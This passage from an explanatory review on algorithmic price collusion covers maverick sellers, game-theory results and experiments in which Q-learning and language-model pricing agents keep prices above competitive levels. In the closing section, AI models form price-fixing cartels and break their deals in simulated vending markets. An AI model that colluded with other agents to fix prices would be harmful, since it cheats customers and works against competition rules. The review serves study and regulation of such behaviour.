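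The Commission's reasoning was less consistent. Only one of the five decisions used the maverick idea solely to argue that the merger would make tacit collusion easier. Most relied mainly on the simpler point that a merged firm has less reason to keep prices low. The consultancy Charles River Associates objected that the word "maverick" adds nothing to such an analysis.

### Bad apples in a crowd

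In a large market, the likelihood that some participants will never cooperate can be enough to destroy collusion. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) models groups in which each player is either rational or a "bad apple" that always takes the same action. In its main example, players are randomly paired to play the prisoner's dilemma without knowing whom they face, and bad apples always defect.

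If everyone is rational and patient, such a group can cooperate. Anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone, and fear of this chain reaction deters cheating. Bad apples would set off the chain reaction anyway, and Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no other strategy can rescue cooperation in a large group. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A rational player can copy a bad apple by always defecting.
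2. The group then behaves exactly as it would with one more bad apple.
3. Nobody knows the exact number of bad apples, and in a large group one more or less is almost equally likely. Copying therefore hardly changes how the player can expect others to behave.
4. In equilibrium, copying cannot be profitable, so bad apples can't earn much more than rational players.
5. A player who defects always earns more than one who cooperates in the same round. Rational players must therefore defect almost all the time too.

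The proof gives an upper limit on how often rational players cooperate:

share of cooperation ≤ Δ(1 + c)/c.

Here c is the smallest advantage of a defector over a cooperator, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Δ measures how much one extra bad apple shifts the probability distribution of the number of bad apples. With the profits of 15, 10, 6 and 2 from the earlier example, c is about 0.31 and the limit is 4.25Δ. If each player has a 1 percent chance of being a bad apple, rational players cooperate at most 17 percent of the time in a group of 10,000, and at most 1.7 percent in a group of a million. In a group of 100, the limit is above 100 percent, so it doesn't restrict cooperation.

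The formula does not include patience, so it applies however patient the players are. It also applies when players can see everyone's actions. In a related result, firms choose how much to produce. If some always produce the competitive amount, perhaps because they don't realize others are trying to collude, total industry profit approaches zero as the number of firms grows.

The theorem depends on anonymity, meaning that a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action. If players recognize their partners, each pair can use its own grim trigger, and sufficiently patient rational players can cooperate with one another while defecting against the bad apples. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that, more generally, cooperation depends on whether the group can punish a defector without punishing everyone else as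 severely. In a large group that relies on voluntary contributions, for example, fines on those who refuse to contribute can sustain cooperation, but rewards for contributors cannot. A general price war is therefore a poor way to punish a maverick, because it hurts every seller. A cartel could punish the maverick more effectively if it could cut prices only for the maverick's customers.

### One possible cooperator

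Uncertainty about a player's type can also create cooperation. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) considers two players who know how many rounds they will play. If both are known to be rational, they never cooperate. They will defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

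Now suppose the second player thinks there is a small chance that the first can only play tit-for-tat, beginning with cooperation. A rational first player has reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because a single departure would reveal that it is rational, and both would defect from then on. The second player expects this and cooperates too. The first player's reputation is worth more than the profit from cheating until near the end of the game.

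Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. With the same profits as before and a 10 percent chance of a tit-for-tat player, defection in the equilibria that are best for the players can occur only in the last 88 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds they would cooperate in at least the first 912. With a 1 percent chance, the limit is 853 rounds. These limits are loose, so defection may start much later.

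Cooperation can last even if both players know that neither is a tit-for-tat player, as long as this is not common knowledge (each knows that the other knows, and so on without end). It also depends on which kind of cooperator a player suspects the other to be. If the second player suspects only that the first enjoys mutual cooperation, and the first has no doubts about the second, both defect throughout. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested the reputation model in the laboratory and found that it predicted people's behavior well.

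Both theorems rest on rational players imitating a committed one, but the consequences of imitation depend on the number of players. Among thousands, one more defector goes almost unnoticed, so a player loses nothing by copying a committed defector. When there are only two players, each notices the other's first defection and responds to it, which makes it worthwhile to copy a committed cooperator. Uncertainty about which players are committed, and to what, may therefore break up collusion in a large anonymous market but help two sellers that watch each other closely to sustain it.

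## Can one maverick agent bring down prices set by colluding AI agents?

In theory, one seller that stops colluding can bring down prices in a market of colluding AI agents, and prices fall further when there are more sellers. With only two or three sellers, prices may hardly fall, and agents that recognize the maverick can work around it. When an experiment added a seller that set prices at random to a market of language-model sellers, prices dropped sharply, but much of the drop came from having one more competitor.

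### A seller that drops its AI agent

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a market in which AI agents set every seller's price. Customers always buy from the cheapest seller, costs are zero, and prices run from 0 to 1. The competitive price is close to 0 and the monopoly price is 1, so the market price is also the collusion index. The agents' strategies form an equilibrium, meaning no seller could earn noticeably more over the whole game if it alone changed its strategy.

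One seller then replaces its agent with a person. The model assumes that this person follows a no-regret strategy, which roughly means usually charging the price that has earned the most so far. The other agents keep their strategies, including any punishments for price cuts.

How far the price falls depends on those punishments. Suppose ten sellers all charge 1 and share the customers equally, so that each earns 0.1 per round. If the agents answer any price cut by charging 0 for good, the maverick's first cut ends collusion completely. A milder threat to charge 0.1 for good deters cheating just as well, because a cheater could then earn no more than 0.1 in each later round, which is what it earned before. If the maverick cuts its price anyway, the agents drop to 0.1 and the maverick settles just below them, so the price falls by 90 percent but not to zero.

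Other punishments can keep the price higher than that, but only up to a point. With N sellers, the highest price that can survive the maverick is roughly (1 + ln N)/N. The argument for ten sellers with equal profits goes as follows:

1. The maverick can't earn more than 0.1 per round after the switch. If it could, switching would have been profitable from the start, and the agents' strategies would not have been an equilibrium.
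2. A no-regret strategy earns about as much as the best fixed price. So no fixed price would have earned the maverick more than 0.1 either.
3. A fixed price p wins all the customers whenever every rival charges more than p. The rivals' lowest price can therefore exceed p in at most a share 0.1/p of rounds. It can be above 0.5 at most 20 percent of the time, and above 0.8 at most 12.5 percent of the time.
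4. Adding up these limits over all prices gives a limit on the average. If c is the most the maverick can earn, the average is at most c + c × ln(1/c). With c = 1/N, this is (1 + ln N)/N, or 0.33 for ten sellers.

The limit is 0.85 for two sellers, 0.52 for five and 0.06 for a hundred. A lone maverick is therefore a weak defense in the two-seller markets that most experiments on AI collusion use.

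Profits may also be unequal. The theorem covers any seller that earned no more than the median profit, which could be as much as 2/N. With ten sellers, c is then 0.2 and the same formula gives 0.52, though the paper's proof uses looser arithmetic and guarantees only 0.86. The 0.33 figure is therefore exact for the least profitable seller and a rough guide for other typical sellers.

Collina and colleagues also show that colluders can reach this limit. When a seller cuts its price, only one designated rival punishes it, and the rest continue to charge 1. The punisher draws a random price each round, which exceeds any given p with probability 0.1/p. The maverick then earns about 0.1 whatever it charges. For example, it wins a fifth of the rounds at a price of 0.5 and a ninth at 0.9. A tiny adjustment to the odds makes a price just below 1 the best choice, so the maverick charges that, and customers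 pay 0.33 on average. Using a single punisher matters because the lowest of nine such prices would average only about 0.11.

### More than one maverick

Two mavericks compete with each other, which puts a limit on prices whatever the remaining agents do. Suppose that M sellers follow no-regret strategies and the average market price is D. All the sellers together earn D per round, so at least one of the mavericks earns D/M or less. Using D/M for c in the formula above gives

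D ≤ (D/M) × (1 + ln(M/D)), which simplifies to D ≤ M/e^(M − 1).

The limit is 0.74 for two mavericks, 0.41 for three, 0.20 for four and 0.09 for five. It does not depend on the number of sellers, how profitable the mavericks were, or whether the agents were in equilibrium, which is why it is higher for two mavericks here than for one typical maverick among ten sellers. With ten sellers, the 0.74 limit holds even if the other eight do everything they can to keep prices up.

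Real prices could be much lower than these worst cases. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that the price converges to the competitive level when both sellers in a two-seller market use a "mean-based" no-regret rule. Such rules favor whichever price has performed best on average, and many common learning algorithms are mean-based.

Prices can still end up high, however, if only one of the two sellers learns, as in the earlier case of a learner facing a rival that picks high prices at random. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that this happens with any no-regret rule, as long as the rival earns at least what random pricing would bring. In their numerical examples, the price stays at about 74 percent of the monopoly level or more. A regulator that required only one of two sellers to use a well-behaved learning rule might therefore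 achieve little.

### When a maverick changes nothing

A no-regret maverick cuts its price only as far as it needs to. If its rivals keep their prices at 1 whatever it does, it earns the most by charging just under 1. Colluders can exploit this in two ways.

The first is to let one seller have the whole market. Suppose that nine agents charge 1 and sell nothing, while the tenth charges 0.99 and serves every customer. The nine threaten to drop their prices to 0 if any of them undercuts the others, but they ignore what the tenth does. If the tenth switches to a no-regret strategy, 0.99 is still its best price, so nothing changes. Collina and colleagues call this equilibrium pathological because the nine gain nothing from it. It resembles a single auction rigged by a cartel, except that the losing bidders in a cartel expect to win later. The paper suggests that regulators may learn more from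 how the less profitable sellers set their prices than from how the most profitable one does.

The other way is to recognize the maverick. So far the agents have used strategies they chose before the maverick appeared. If they know who it is, they can exempt it from punishment and continue to police one another. The maverick then charges just under 1 and the market price stays there, however many sellers there are. In this simple version the maverick takes all the profit, but with at least four sellers, the agents can keep a share by having one of them compete with the maverick at random prices while the others stay at 1.

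How likely colluding agents are to adapt to a maverick depends on the kind of agent. A Q-learning agent usually stops learning before its owner deploys it, so it can respond only in ways it has already learned. Collina and colleagues expect that more capable language models could notice a maverick and adapt during use. The theorem about anonymous groups in the previous section has a similar weakness, because colluders do better once they can tell the agents apart.

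A profit-seeking maverick may also fail to bring down high prices that don't rest on an equilibrium, such as those of Tran and Yu's agents that ignored price cuts. It could undercut such agents slightly and leave prices almost as high as before. A maverick that always charged a low price would avoid this problem, at least where customers all buy from the cheapest seller, but it would have to give up profit.

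### A random seller among language models

Garra tested a maverick on language models in the standard simulated market. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents competed with a simple program that drew a new price between 1.43 and 1.52 in every round. The middle of this range is 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, so the program was not designed to undercut anyone.

Garra compared this entrant with two remedies that did not add a seller. The first was a warning in the agents' instructions that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices "may trigger intervention or penalties". The second was a hidden penalty, which the simulation calculated each round by estimating the damages each agent owed for charging more than the competitive price and multiplying them by the chance of being caught. It then subtracted the penalty from the agent's profit. Both the damages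 and the chance of being caught grew when high prices persisted. The agents saw only their reduced profit, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had worked out why it was lower.

The penalty follows a model by Harrington in which a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually charges, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

Garra ran each version seven times with each of the two prompts from Fish and colleagues' experiment and averaged prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds:

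| Remedy | Price, profit prompt | Collusion index | Runs above competitive price | Price, undercutting prompt | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| Random entrant | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

The warning more than halved the collusion index under the profit prompt, though prices usually stayed above the competitive level. The penalty brought prices close to that level. Neither lowered prices under the undercutting prompt, where the agents were not colluding.

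The penalty lowered prices more than its size would suggest. Colluding at a moderate price was still more profitable than competing. By Garra's formula, two agents that both charged 1.65 would each have kept about 26.9 per round after the penalty, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price. The agents may have lowered their prices further because their profits shrank whenever prices stayed high, which would make high prices look like a mistake. More patient or more capable agents might find the moderate price that earns them more.

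### How much of the fall was ordinary competition?

The entrant had the largest effect on prices, but any third seller would have lowered them by taking some of the two agents' customers. With a third seller, the competitive benchmark price falls from 1.47 to 1.39. The monopoly benchmark, now the price that maximizes the two agents' joint profit, falls from 1.92 to 1.56. The monopoly benchmark falls further because even perfect colluders now lose customers to a seller they don't control.

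These new benchmarks explain a large part of the result. Without the entrant, agents with the profit prompt had a collusion index of 0.57. If they had colluded exactly as much as before, they would have charged

1.39 + 0.57 × (1.56 − 1.39) ≈ 1.49.

About 60 percent of the fall in price (0.24 of about 0.41) would have happened even if the agents had colluded as much as before. This estimate assumes that the index is the right thing to hold constant. A more cautious estimate starts from the new monopoly price. Two perfect colluders would charge at most 1.56, which is 0.17 less than the agents charged before, so at least 41 percent of the fall is due to the extra seller's effect on the market.

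The results for the agents with the undercutting prompt support this reading. Their average price fell from 1.40 to 1.29 when the entrant arrived, even though they had not been colluding.

The rest of the fall took prices below the new competitive price, so it was not a return to normal competition either. Each agent would earn about 12.4 per round at 1.33, compared with 13.9 at 1.39. An agent whose rival charged 1.33 would have earned only 1.5 percent more by charging about 1.38, so the mistake was easy to miss. Garra also doubts that prices this low are the right goal for a regulator.

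Some evidence suggests that the entrant disrupted how the agents reacted to each other. Under the profit prompt, when one agent changed its price by 10 cents, the other moved its price by about 1.7 cents in the following round. With the entrant present, it moved by 0.2 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from no reaction. But under the hidden penalty, the reaction was stronger, at 4.3 cents, even though prices were close to competitive. The size of this reaction is therefore a poor measure of collusion on its own.

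The agents' notes show a similar pattern when counted per run. Garra found 1,610 sentences about price wars without a remedy, 503 with the warning, 670 with the penalty and 160 with the entrant. The first count appears to come from 42 runs and the others from 14 each, which gives about 38 sentences per run with no remedy, 36 with the warning, 48 with the penalty and 11 with the entrant. Only the entrant seems to have made the agents think less about price wars.

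These results don't show that randomness helped. The entrant's price varied by only 9 cents, and the two agents could still see each other's prices. A seller that always charged 1.47 would have lowered the competitive price to the same 1.39. Garra did not test such a seller or a third language model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an unpredictable competitor from that of an ordinary one.

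The numbers are also rough, because they come from one model and seven runs per condition. A regulator that wanted to copy the remedy would need goods to sell as well as a pricing program, which is one reason Garra considers penalties more practical.

### People among the algorithms

Collina and colleagues' maverick is a person, and laboratory experiments have put real people into markets with pricing algorithms. In Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), two or three sellers competed for 60 simulated customers, each willing to pay up to 4. Sellers chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and the cheapest seller got all the customers. The competitive price was 1 and the monopoly price was 4. After each round, the game had a 95 percent chance of continuing.

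Collusion was worth sustaining in every version of this market. Two sellers earn 120 each at the monopoly price and 30 each at the competitive price, while a seller that undercuts the other at a price of 3 earns 180. By the grim-trigger formula, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.4 to sustain collusion, and three need at least 0.625. The chance of another round was equivalent to a discount factor of 0.95.

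The algorithms were Q-learning agents that Werner trained beforehand and then froze, so they did not learn from the people they played against. The most successful ones had learned win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats a choice that paid off and changes one that did not. In the simplest form of this strategy, an agent that has been undercut switches to the low price, then returns to the high price once both sellers have charged the low one. A human maverick who repeatedly undercut such an agent at 3, then matched its low price of 1 in the next round, would average 105 per round, less than the 120 from cooperating.

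In two-seller markets, prices were highest when algorithms set both. Replacing one algorithm with a person lowered prices to about the level in markets with only people. Werner notes that margins at the German petrol stations followed a similar pattern. One seller who doesn't use an algorithm may therefore keep prices down even in a market of two, but only to the extent that people compete with each other.

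Results were less consistent in markets with three sellers. Markets with one algorithm and two people were more competitive than markets with three people. As more sellers used algorithms, prices could rise again and even exceed those in all-human markets, especially when the people had little experience. So a single person is not a reliable maverick, and in some markets the algorithm disrupted collusion instead.

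In a 2023 experiment by Hans-Theo Normann and Martin Sternberg, which Werner summarizes, a lone algorithm had the opposite effect. It too shared a market with two people, but it played tit-for-tat, and the market became more collusive than one with three people. Telling participants whether they faced a computer made no difference. The contrast suggests that an agent's strategy matters more than whether it is a person or a program. Tit-for-tat is easy to understand and rewards cooperation immediately, which may have helped people settle on high prices.

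Andreas Schauer and Daniel Schnurr found that prices in some mixed markets were lower than in markets with only people. Collina and colleagues attribute the lower prices to difficulty in coordinating. If they are right, a person can lower prices without refusing to collude, just by being hard for an algorithm to predict. This effect may fade as people and algorithms get used to each other, much as experience changed the results in Werner's three-seller markets.

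### A maverick run by the regulator

A regulator could also put its own agent into the market. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) studied this in a simulated electricity market where a few operators each use a Q-learning agent to run batteries for many households. A battery earns money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive. Each use narrows the gap between the two prices, so operators can raise their profits if they all use their batteries less. The agents saw only past prices and their own profits, yet they quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive.

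*Algorithms in Power Markets*, Abada and Lambin's early summary of the work, describes an attempt to stop collusion by adding a player, possibly run by a regulator. Its goal was either to maximize the benefit to society as a whole or to minimize the other players' excess profits. To the researchers' surprise, it did little to discipline the market. An incentive to oppose collusion therefore does not guarantee that an agent will learn how.

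Two other remedies worked better. The first broke up the fleets so that each small battery had its own independent algorithm. This resembles adding sellers more than adding a maverick, since more parties would have to collude. The second did use a regulated participant, such as the transmission grid's operator, which took part in the market while the algorithms were still learning and steered them away from collusion. The 2023 article also reports that intervening during learning can succeed.

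The timing may matter because Abada and Lambin trace the high profits to imperfect exploration, meaning the agents had not tried enough alternatives, rather than to sophisticated threats. An agent that has settled on a profitable habit has little reason to test anything else. A participant that arrives early and changes which actions are profitable can prevent the habit from forming, instead of having to break it later.

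Training agents alongside a maverick could also backfire. Collina and colleagues expect agents that encountered human behavior in training to be harder for a human maverick to disrupt. Agents that meet a regulator's maverick every day might learn to compete, as the battery operators did, or they might learn to recognize it and keep colluding with one another. The regulator could not necessarily tell which had happened from prices during training, but could check by removing the maverick afterwards or replacing it with one the agents had never met.

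## Which differences between AI agents weaken collusion, and which strengthen it?

A difference between agents weakens collusion if it leaves one of them with little reason to keep prices high, or unable to predict what the others will do. Using models of different sizes or from different companies does not reliably have either effect. Some mixed groups colluded more than the average of their members, because one agent kept prices high and the others followed.

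### Differences in patience, data and size

Keppo and colleagues tested several differences between agents in the standard simulated market. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The instructions gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted ones a discount factor of 0. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if all prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds in a row.

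| Agents | Average price | Above 1.47 | Collusion index | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 0.00 | 159 |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 | 195 |
| Patient and short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 | 141 |
| Unequal data | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 | 151 |
| LLM and frozen Q-learning | 1.51 | 2% | 0.07 | never |
| LLM and Q-learning, still learning | 1.58 | 8% | 0.24 | never |
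| 32B and 14B models | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 | 458 |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 1.00 | 208 |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 0.42 | 542 |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | 0.26 | never |

The percentages use 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, as the baseline for every price, while the index uses the correct benchmarks for each number of sellers. Where prices never settled, the table gives the lowest price in round 1,000, so the average price may have been higher.

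Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one may weaken collusion only because it lowers their average patience. Keppo and colleagues found that two patient agents priced 22 percent above the competitive level, two short-sighted agents priced at that level, and a mixed pair priced 10 percent above it. The mixed pair's result is almost exactly the 11 percent midpoint we would expect if each agent's patience affected the price regardless of its partner's. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when agents differ, but this result doesn't show that the difference itself mattered.

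The grim-trigger model predicts something more drastic. The short-sighted seller would always undercut, so the mixed pair should not have colluded at all.

The mixed pair's prices may be explained without threats. Suppose the short-sighted agent always charges the price that earns it the most against its rival's last price. If the patient agent charges 1.64, the short-sighted agent will charge about 1.54. The patient agent then earns 23.7 per round, slightly more than the 22.3 it would earn by competing, and no other fixed price would earn it more. These two prices average 8 percent above the competitive level. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the short-sighted agent charged 1.60.

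In the experiment on unequal data, one agent saw its rival's past prices and the other saw only its own results. Prices were well below those set by two fully informed agents, as the earlier formula for missed cheating would suggest. In the run described in detail, the uninformed agent held its price at 1.60, while the informed one tried 1.65, got no response and settled at 1.55. The experiment included no pair in which neither agent saw the other's prices, so the lower prices could come from the agents having less information overall rather than unequal information.

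### The same test with GPT-5-mini

Keppo and colleagues repeated these conditions five times each with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model from OpenAI. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, and two short-sighted ones charged 1.05, barely more than the cost of 1. The mixed pair charged 2.00, far above the midpoint of 1.68 between those two prices, so the patient agent had much more influence on the price than the short-sighted one.

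The mixed pair also came closer to the profits of a perfect cartel. Two patient agents charged more than the monopoly price of 1.92 and lost many of their customers. If both charged 2.31 throughout, each would earn 23.9 per round, hardly more than by competing. At the mixed pair's average price, each would earn 33.3, close to the maximum of 33.75. At the 2.09 charged by the pair with unequal data, each would earn 31.8. These differences between agents lowered prices but made collusion more profitable.

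A short instruction to avoid collusion had a larger effect than any difference between the agents. It cut the price charged by two patient agents from 2.31 to 1.04. Each agent would earn only about 2 per round at that price, so a seller would have little reason to include the instruction voluntarily.

### Partners that have never met

Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent appeared to prevent collusion almost completely. Keppo and colleagues first trained Q-learning agents against each other until their strategies had not changed for 100,000 rounds. They then paired one of these agents with a language model, either freezing the Q-learning agent's strategy or letting it keep learning. The language model kept its price steady and wrote that it hoped to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning agent's price kept jumping around.

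A thousand rounds are too few to judge an agent that is still learning. The agent revises one table entry per round, so in that many rounds it could revise less than a third of a table as large as the ones Calvano and colleagues' agents used. It also chose its price at random in about a quarter of the rounds, mostly early on. If prices change every 15 minutes, the result describes only about the first ten days of such a pairing.

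The failure might also be unrelated to using two kinds of algorithm. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning agents and then gave each agent a partner from another pair. The new partners used the same algorithm and settings, and differed only in the random numbers used in their training. During training, the agents' profits had reached 70 to 87 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With new partners and frozen strategies, the agents stopped colluding and did not resume.

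The agents had learned to collude with one particular partner. Suppose both agents in one pair respond to a price cut by charging $3 for a round and then returning to $5, while both agents in another pair charge $2 for a round before returning to $5. If we match an agent from each pair, a price cut leads one to charge $3 and the other $2. Neither agent saw this combination often in training, so their responses to it may be mostly left over from early experiments. The two may never return to $5, although each did so reliably with its old partner.

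Collusion recovered slowly when Eschenbaum and colleagues let the agents continue learning. The original training had taken more than two million rounds on average. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reports that in earlier studies of rematched agents, collusion returned after roughly 40,000 rounds. That is about 14 months if the agents set prices every 15 minutes, or 110 years if they set them once a day. Unfamiliarity between agents can therefore protect customers for much longer in markets where prices change less often.

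Hiding information made collusion easier to transfer to a new partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues' agents learned simpler strategies when they could see only their own last price. At some cost levels, these strategies still led to high profits, which stayed almost the same when the agents changed partners. So a marketplace that hides rivals' prices might make collusion harder to learn but easier to transfer to a new rival. Companies could also make collusion more robust by agreeing on how to design their algorithms, even if they trained them separately.

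Luo and colleagues asked which strategies sellers would choose if they knew they would face an unfamiliar competitor. They gave each seller a menu of trained Q-learning strategies and learning speeds, and looked for combinations that neither seller would want to change. With equal costs, one such combination had a profit gain of about 70 percent after 10,000 rounds, and another about 50 percent. When one seller's costs were 20 percent lower, collusion did not last. The lower-cost seller mostly chose a competitive strategy that adapted slowly, because it had more to gain from undercutting. But lowering both sellers' costs also reduced collusion, so part of this effect comes from low costs rather than unequal ones.

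Language models depended less on a familiar partner. In the same study, GPT-5-mini agents received records of earlier games before meeting each other. Agents without such records usually competed. An agent with records of games against tit-for-tat and instructions to predict its rival's strategy could sometimes restore high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly trying them. These games lasted only 50 rounds and allowed four prices, which makes coordination easier than in a real market.

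Mixing newer learning algorithms may still weaken collusion. Deng and colleagues found that pairing PPO with deep Q-learning tended to make high prices less likely. But each of these algorithms already priced fairly close to the competitive level against the same algorithm, so there was little collusion for mixing to reduce.

### Leaders and followers

A difference in model size hardly affected prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. Their 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter version settled at almost the same price as two copies of the larger model, but took more than twice as long.

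In one run, the larger model acted as a leader. Over the first 344 rounds, it changed its price 48 times and averaged 1.82, while the smaller model changed its price 83 times and averaged 1.89. The smaller model gradually learned to keep its price between 1.80 and 1.85. The larger model then dropped its price to 1.75 and kept it there.

This arrangement can last because both sellers gain from it. At prices of 1.75 and 1.80, the larger model earns 34.3 per round and the smaller one 30.0, while each would earn only 22.3 by competing. The smaller model would therefore lose money by starting a price war over the 5-cent gap. Clear roles also settle who moves first and who adjusts, which two equal sellers have to work out by trial and error. However, Keppo and colleagues did not test two copies of the smaller model, so we can't tell whether the mixed pair colluded more or less than the average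 of the two same-model pairs.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, compared combinations of models from different companies. Each market had four sellers, run by the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning at its lowest setting. The agents could not exchange messages. Lee ran every combination 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the profit gain over the last 50 rounds.

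In markets with four copies of one model, the profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's gain was negative because its agents' average price of 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, drove customers away, not because the agents were competing.

| Models in the market | Average of the unmixed markets | Mixed market | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
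| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | +0.16 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | +0.25 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | +0.06 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | −0.36 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.38 |

Mixing models made no significant difference on average, but its effect seems to have depended on whether Gemini was present. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, until Gemini and Claude more or less stopped reacting. Markets with higher opening prices tended to settle at higher prices, so two Gemini agents could lead the others to settle on higher prices too.

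Leading reduced Gemini's profit. In markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and that small gap shifted about a quarter of the total gain from collusion to DeepSeek. After the first 30 rounds, a Gemini agent that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time. In Keppo and colleagues' pair, by contrast, the early price leader later became the cheaper seller and earned more, so leading early doesn't determine which model earns more in the end.

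The market with all four models is the best evidence in these experiments that diversity can protect customers. Half of its runs ended near the competitive level, and customers kept almost all the benefit they would have had under competition. But this market included GPT, which may have been an accidental maverick because its agents kept changing their prices. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Lee did not test a market with only the other three models, which would have shown whether diversity or GPT's price changes kept prices down. The individual differences in the table are also uncertain. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the difference for the four-model market remained significant, and only in one of two tests.

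An experiment with pairs of sellers also found little benefit from mixing models. In *Institutional AI* (2026), language models chose how much of each of two products to sell, and they could collude by dividing the products between them. Half of the 90 runs without special rules reached the most severe levels of collusion. Lee reports that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

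### Why three sellers charged more than two

More sellers usually means less collusion, but Keppo and colleagues' three patient agents charged 2.00, compared with 1.80 for two. A higher monopoly price accounts for 8 cents of that 20-cent difference. With a third product to choose from, fewer customers leave when prices rise, so a perfect cartel would charge 2.00 with three sellers, compared with 1.92 with two.

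The rest may be because the monopoly price for three sellers happens to be a round number, which agents that can't communicate might easily settle on. One agent wrote that 2.00 was the best price because it matched what its competitors charged. Changing the sellers' costs so that the monopoly price was no longer round would test this explanation.

The jump is smaller when measured by profit. Two agents charging 1.80 would have a profit gain of about 90 percent, three charging 2.00 would have 100 percent, and four charging 1.63 would have 57 percent. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents had similar figures for two and four sellers, but only 64 percent for three.

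The competitive price falls as more agents sell, from 1.37 for three to 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Compared with these prices, three agents charged 46 percent too much and four charged 23 percent too much. Five agents had not agreed on a price but still charged at least 15 percent too much. Keppo and colleagues describe the five as nearly competitive, at 3 percent above the benchmark, but their benchmark does not account for the lower competitive price with five sellers.

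Temptation to cheat is unlikely to explain why the larger groups did worse. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price under a grim-trigger strategy rises from 0.39 with two sellers to 0.49 with three, 0.56 with four and 0.62 with five, but the instructions gave every agent a discount factor of 0.95, well above all of these. The agents' notes suggest that they instead had trouble predicting one another. Agents in groups of three wrote confidently about matching their competitors, while those in groups of five wrote about tracking everyone's prices and avoiding a race to the bottom. Larger groups also have to meet a stricter definition of settling, because more prices have to stay close together.

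Other models can collude in larger groups. Lee's markets all had four sellers, and when the sellers were all Claude or all Gemini, they still captured more than 70 percent of the gain from collusion. A rule that four sellers are safe, based on one model that struggled to coordinate at that number, would fail with another model.

### German petrol stations

Field evidence suggests that one seller without pricing software can be enough to keep margins from rising. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Deng and colleagues report that algorithmic pricing raised the average station's margin by 9 percent. The 28 percent rise in two-station markets mentioned earlier occurred only when both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. According to Lee, margins did not rise when only one had.

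This is clearer evidence than the patience experiment that a difference between agents matters. If each station's software had raised margins independently, margins should have risen about half as much, or 14 percent, when only one station adopted it. They did not rise, as we would expect if high prices required both stations to take part.

Keppo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that collusion may require similar algorithms. But the comparison is between stations with software and stations without it. Two stations with software might use quite different programs, so we can't tell from the finding whether a mixture of programs would have kept margins down.

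### Newer models that can send messages

Tests with stronger models from 2026 suggest that agents from different companies can agree on prices if allowed to talk. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has models run competing vending machines in a simulation. In its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 competed with the older Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5, and only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

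A later test had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 compete for a simulated year. The models could email one another under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices after learning that their vending machines would share a busy street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it.

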